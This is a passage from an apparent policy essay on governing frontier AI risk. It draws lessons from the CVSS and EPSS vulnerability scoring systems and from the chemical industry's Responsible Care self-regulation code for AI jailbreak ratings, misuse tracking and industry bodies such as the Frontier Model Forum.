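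Some parts of the estimate can still be tested. People attack safeguards every day, so errors in a developer's figure for the share of attacks blocked can show up within weeks, at least for common techniques. Trials with volunteers can test the uplift factor on single steps of an attack. The number of serious attackers and their chance of success without AI mostly can't be measured, so a custodian should set both by convention to stop developers from adjusting them to suit themselves.

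### CVSS, a severity score that people use as a risk score

In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. An advisory council to the US president commissioned it, published the first version in 2005 and chose the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to maintain it. FIRST's members are teams that respond to break-ins at companies, governments and universities. A FIRST working group issued new versions in 2007, 2015, 2019 and 2023.

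To score a flaw, an analyst answers a short set of questions. Can an attacker exploit it over the internet? Does the attack need special conditions, a password, or a careless click by a user? How badly does it damage the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system? Each answer has a fixed number. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*))

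exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of secrecy, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 at the highest level. A flaw that gives an attacker full control gets an impact of 5.9. If anybody on the internet can use it easily, without a password or a victim's click, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9, and the score is 9.8, which counts as "critical". If the analyst decides that the attack needs special conditions, the 0.77 becomes 0.44 and the score drops to 8.1, which counts as "high", so a dispute over this one answer can change which deadline applies.

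CVSS spread because it is free and quick, and because the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, published a score for nearly every flaw on the public list, so most users never had to calculate one. Other bodies then wrote the scores into their rules. The payment card industry generally fails a company's external security scan if it finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher. In 2019 the US government gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high ones. FIRST had no power to compel any of this, and no AI method has yet achieved this kind of adoption.

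This success created the main problem. The widely used score describes how bad a flaw is, but not whether anyone is attacking it or whether the affected machine matters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in 2018 that people were using a measure of severity as if it were a measure of risk, and that FIRST had never properly justified the formula's constants. Its inputs are ranked categories ("low", "high"), so multiplying and adding them gives a precise-looking decimal with no clear meaning. A flaw rated 8, for example, is not twice as dangerous as one rated 4.

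FIRST agreed with much of this. Its 2019 guide to version 3.1 states that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and version 4.0 gave separate names to the basic score and to the fuller scores that account for threats and the user's own systems. CVSS had offered such adjustments from the start, but they take work, and most people still use the basic score. A warning in a guide also has little effect once a contract or regulation refers to the score.

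Updating was also slow. FIRST took eight years to replace version 2 with version 3, which came out in 2015, and the national database kept issuing version 2 scores for new flaws until July 2022. Version 2 rated Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a large share of the world's secure websites, at 5.0 out of 10 because the flaw exposed only part of a system's memory and changed nothing. Version 3 would have rated it 7.5.

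CVSS has a weakness similar to one that worries critics of the Frontier Model Forum. Software makers help write the system and often score the flaws in their own products, and a low score looks better and means less urgent work. To guard against this, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it, so a customer who thinks a maker wrongly claimed "special conditions" can change that answer and recalculate. The Forum's jailbreak ratings would gain a lot from the same rule.

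Consistency is harder to achieve. In a 2024 study, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate the same flaws and found that they disagreed on several of the rating questions. When 59 of them rated the flaws again months later, 68 per cent changed the severity of at least some. These people used CVSS at work, and its formula had been developed over about twenty years. The Forum's plan to test whether different assessors agree is therefore worth carrying out before any law or contract depends on its ratings.

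The jailbreak scale could also repeat the confusion over risk, because it doesn't measure how many attackers there are. Regulators who write one of its tiers into a rule will be tempted to treat that tier as a measure of danger.

In early 2024 NIST cut back its scoring for lack of resources, leaving a backlog of thousands of new software flaws without a score from the national database. FIRST still owned the text of the scoring method, but users had come to depend on one government office to apply it. Any AI custodian that leaves testing to a body like CAISI should expect the same problem.

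### EPSS and daily re-estimation

FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates something CVSS does not: the chance that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS is a machine-learning model trained on records of real attacks that security companies supply from their sensors. It also uses facts about each flaw, such as its age, the software's maker and whether attack code is public. FIRST recalculates every score daily and has replaced the model several times since 2021.

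EPSS forecasts can be checked against actual attacks, so their errors can be seen publicly. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 10 per cent chance each, attackers should try to exploit about 100 of them within the month, and FIRST can count how many they did. In a comparison for October 2023, FIRST examined about 139,000 published flaws, of which attackers tried to exploit roughly 3,850 in 30 days.

| Rule for what to fix | Flaws to fix | Of these, attacked | Attacked flaws missed |
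|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | about 80,000 | about 3,200 | about 700 |
| EPSS chance of 10% or more | about 3,700 | about 2,400 | about 1,400 |

A team following the EPSS rule would do less than a twentieth of the work of a team following the CVSS rule and still cover almost two thirds of the flaws under attack. But it would miss twice as many of those flaws, and EPSS doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do. The two systems work best together, with CVSS rating the potential harm and EPSS estimating the likelihood of an attack.

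EPSS learns only from attacks that its partners' sensors detect, so its data may miss a quiet attack by a skilled state group. Its estimate is for the internet as a whole, not for any one organisation. Users can recalculate a CVSS score by hand, but they have to take an EPSS score largely on trust until data on actual attacks come in.

Even so, FIRST has shown that one custodian can maintain both a slowly revised standard and frequently updated scores. The CVSS working group can spend four years debating the wording of a question while EPSS scores change overnight, and neither process delays the other. EPSS is also harder for interested parties to distort, because forecasts they pushed down would prove wrong within weeks.

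For AI, this approach would suit frequent kinds of misuse, such as jailbreak attempts, phishing and automated break-ins. If developers pooled their logs of these attempts, as the security companies do for EPSS, a custodian could publish a weekly estimate of how often each known technique gets past safeguards, then check it against the following week's logs. Developers might object that the logs reveal customers' behaviour and the developers' own weaknesses. But they already share some of this information through the Forum, and a custodian could publish the pooled rates without naming the companies.

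The comparison does not extend from frequent misuse to catastrophe. A filter that stops 99 per cent of ordinary jailbreak attempts may stop far fewer by a patient expert who wants a pathogen, and there would be too few such experts to affect the average. A model trained on common attacks would make its most confident predictions about the cases that matter least. For biological risk, the custodian would still need scenarios and expert judgement, and the daily number would serve as a warning that safeguards in general had weakened.

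### Responsible Care without sanctions

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, is the closest match to the Frontier Model Forum. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public stopped distinguishing between good and bad chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. According to Nash, who studied such codes across US trade associations, they arise in industries that the public regards as unsafe or unable to control themselves.

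The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters from emergency planning to waste. It required actions but set no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

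King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined whether the programme's members polluted less. This was possible because US law had required both members' and non-members' factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

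They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of factory and each year, they estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size, then measured how far each plant was above or below that amount. A big plant in a heavily polluting industry could therefore score well if it polluted less than expected for its type and size.

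Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version that looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving. King and Lenox therefore concluded with some confidence that the programme had not made members improve faster, but were more cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

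Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the rate of improvement rose only among non-members. Responsible Care may have sheltered its members from criticism and shifted the pressure to other firms. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully at the start and looked dirtier than they were, which would have made later progress harder for them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats three problems as common to such codes: poor performers join to avoid scrutiny, members promise more than they do, and outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

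The association changed the programme in 2002, thirteen years after it began. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry as responding to the research that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party checks. Members later also had to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

The evidence on the later version is more favourable but thinner. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. He thinks the changes to the programme helped. The finding is somewhat more credible because it comes from one of the programme's best-known critics. But a company that cares about pollution may be more likely both to join and to set up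 such a system, so it is hard to say how much the auditors contributed.

King also found that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fear. Barnett and King found that it reduced the damage that one member's troubles did to the rest of the industry. Companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without making anybody safer. AI developers have a similar interest, since a disaster caused by one of them would lead to rules for all of them. If a shared method mainly persuaded the public that such a disaster was one company's fault, the others would have less reason to prevent the next one.

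The Forum and the chemical industry's group are both trade associations that let each member set its own targets, and neither has a record of punishing anyone. Their memberships are less alike. Heavily polluting chemical companies joined for cover, whereas the AI companies with the worst safety grades are all outside the Forum. That could change if membership began to bring legal protection, because careless developers would then have a reason to join.

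King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another scholar had judged a success. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a federal regulator backed it. It twice gave its assessments of plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete harder, and no regulator in the United States with that kind of power backs the Forum or the planned Authority.

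Outside audits would help with AI if the auditors tested models as well as management systems. The chemical record also depended on a law that made every company report the same figures, including those that had refused to join. King and Lenox doubted that such a study would have been possible in most other industries. An AI equivalent would be a public register of serious incidents and near misses covering every frontier developer, whether or not it had signed anything. With around a dozen companies to compare instead of 1,500, researchers would have to rely more on the details of each incident than on averages.
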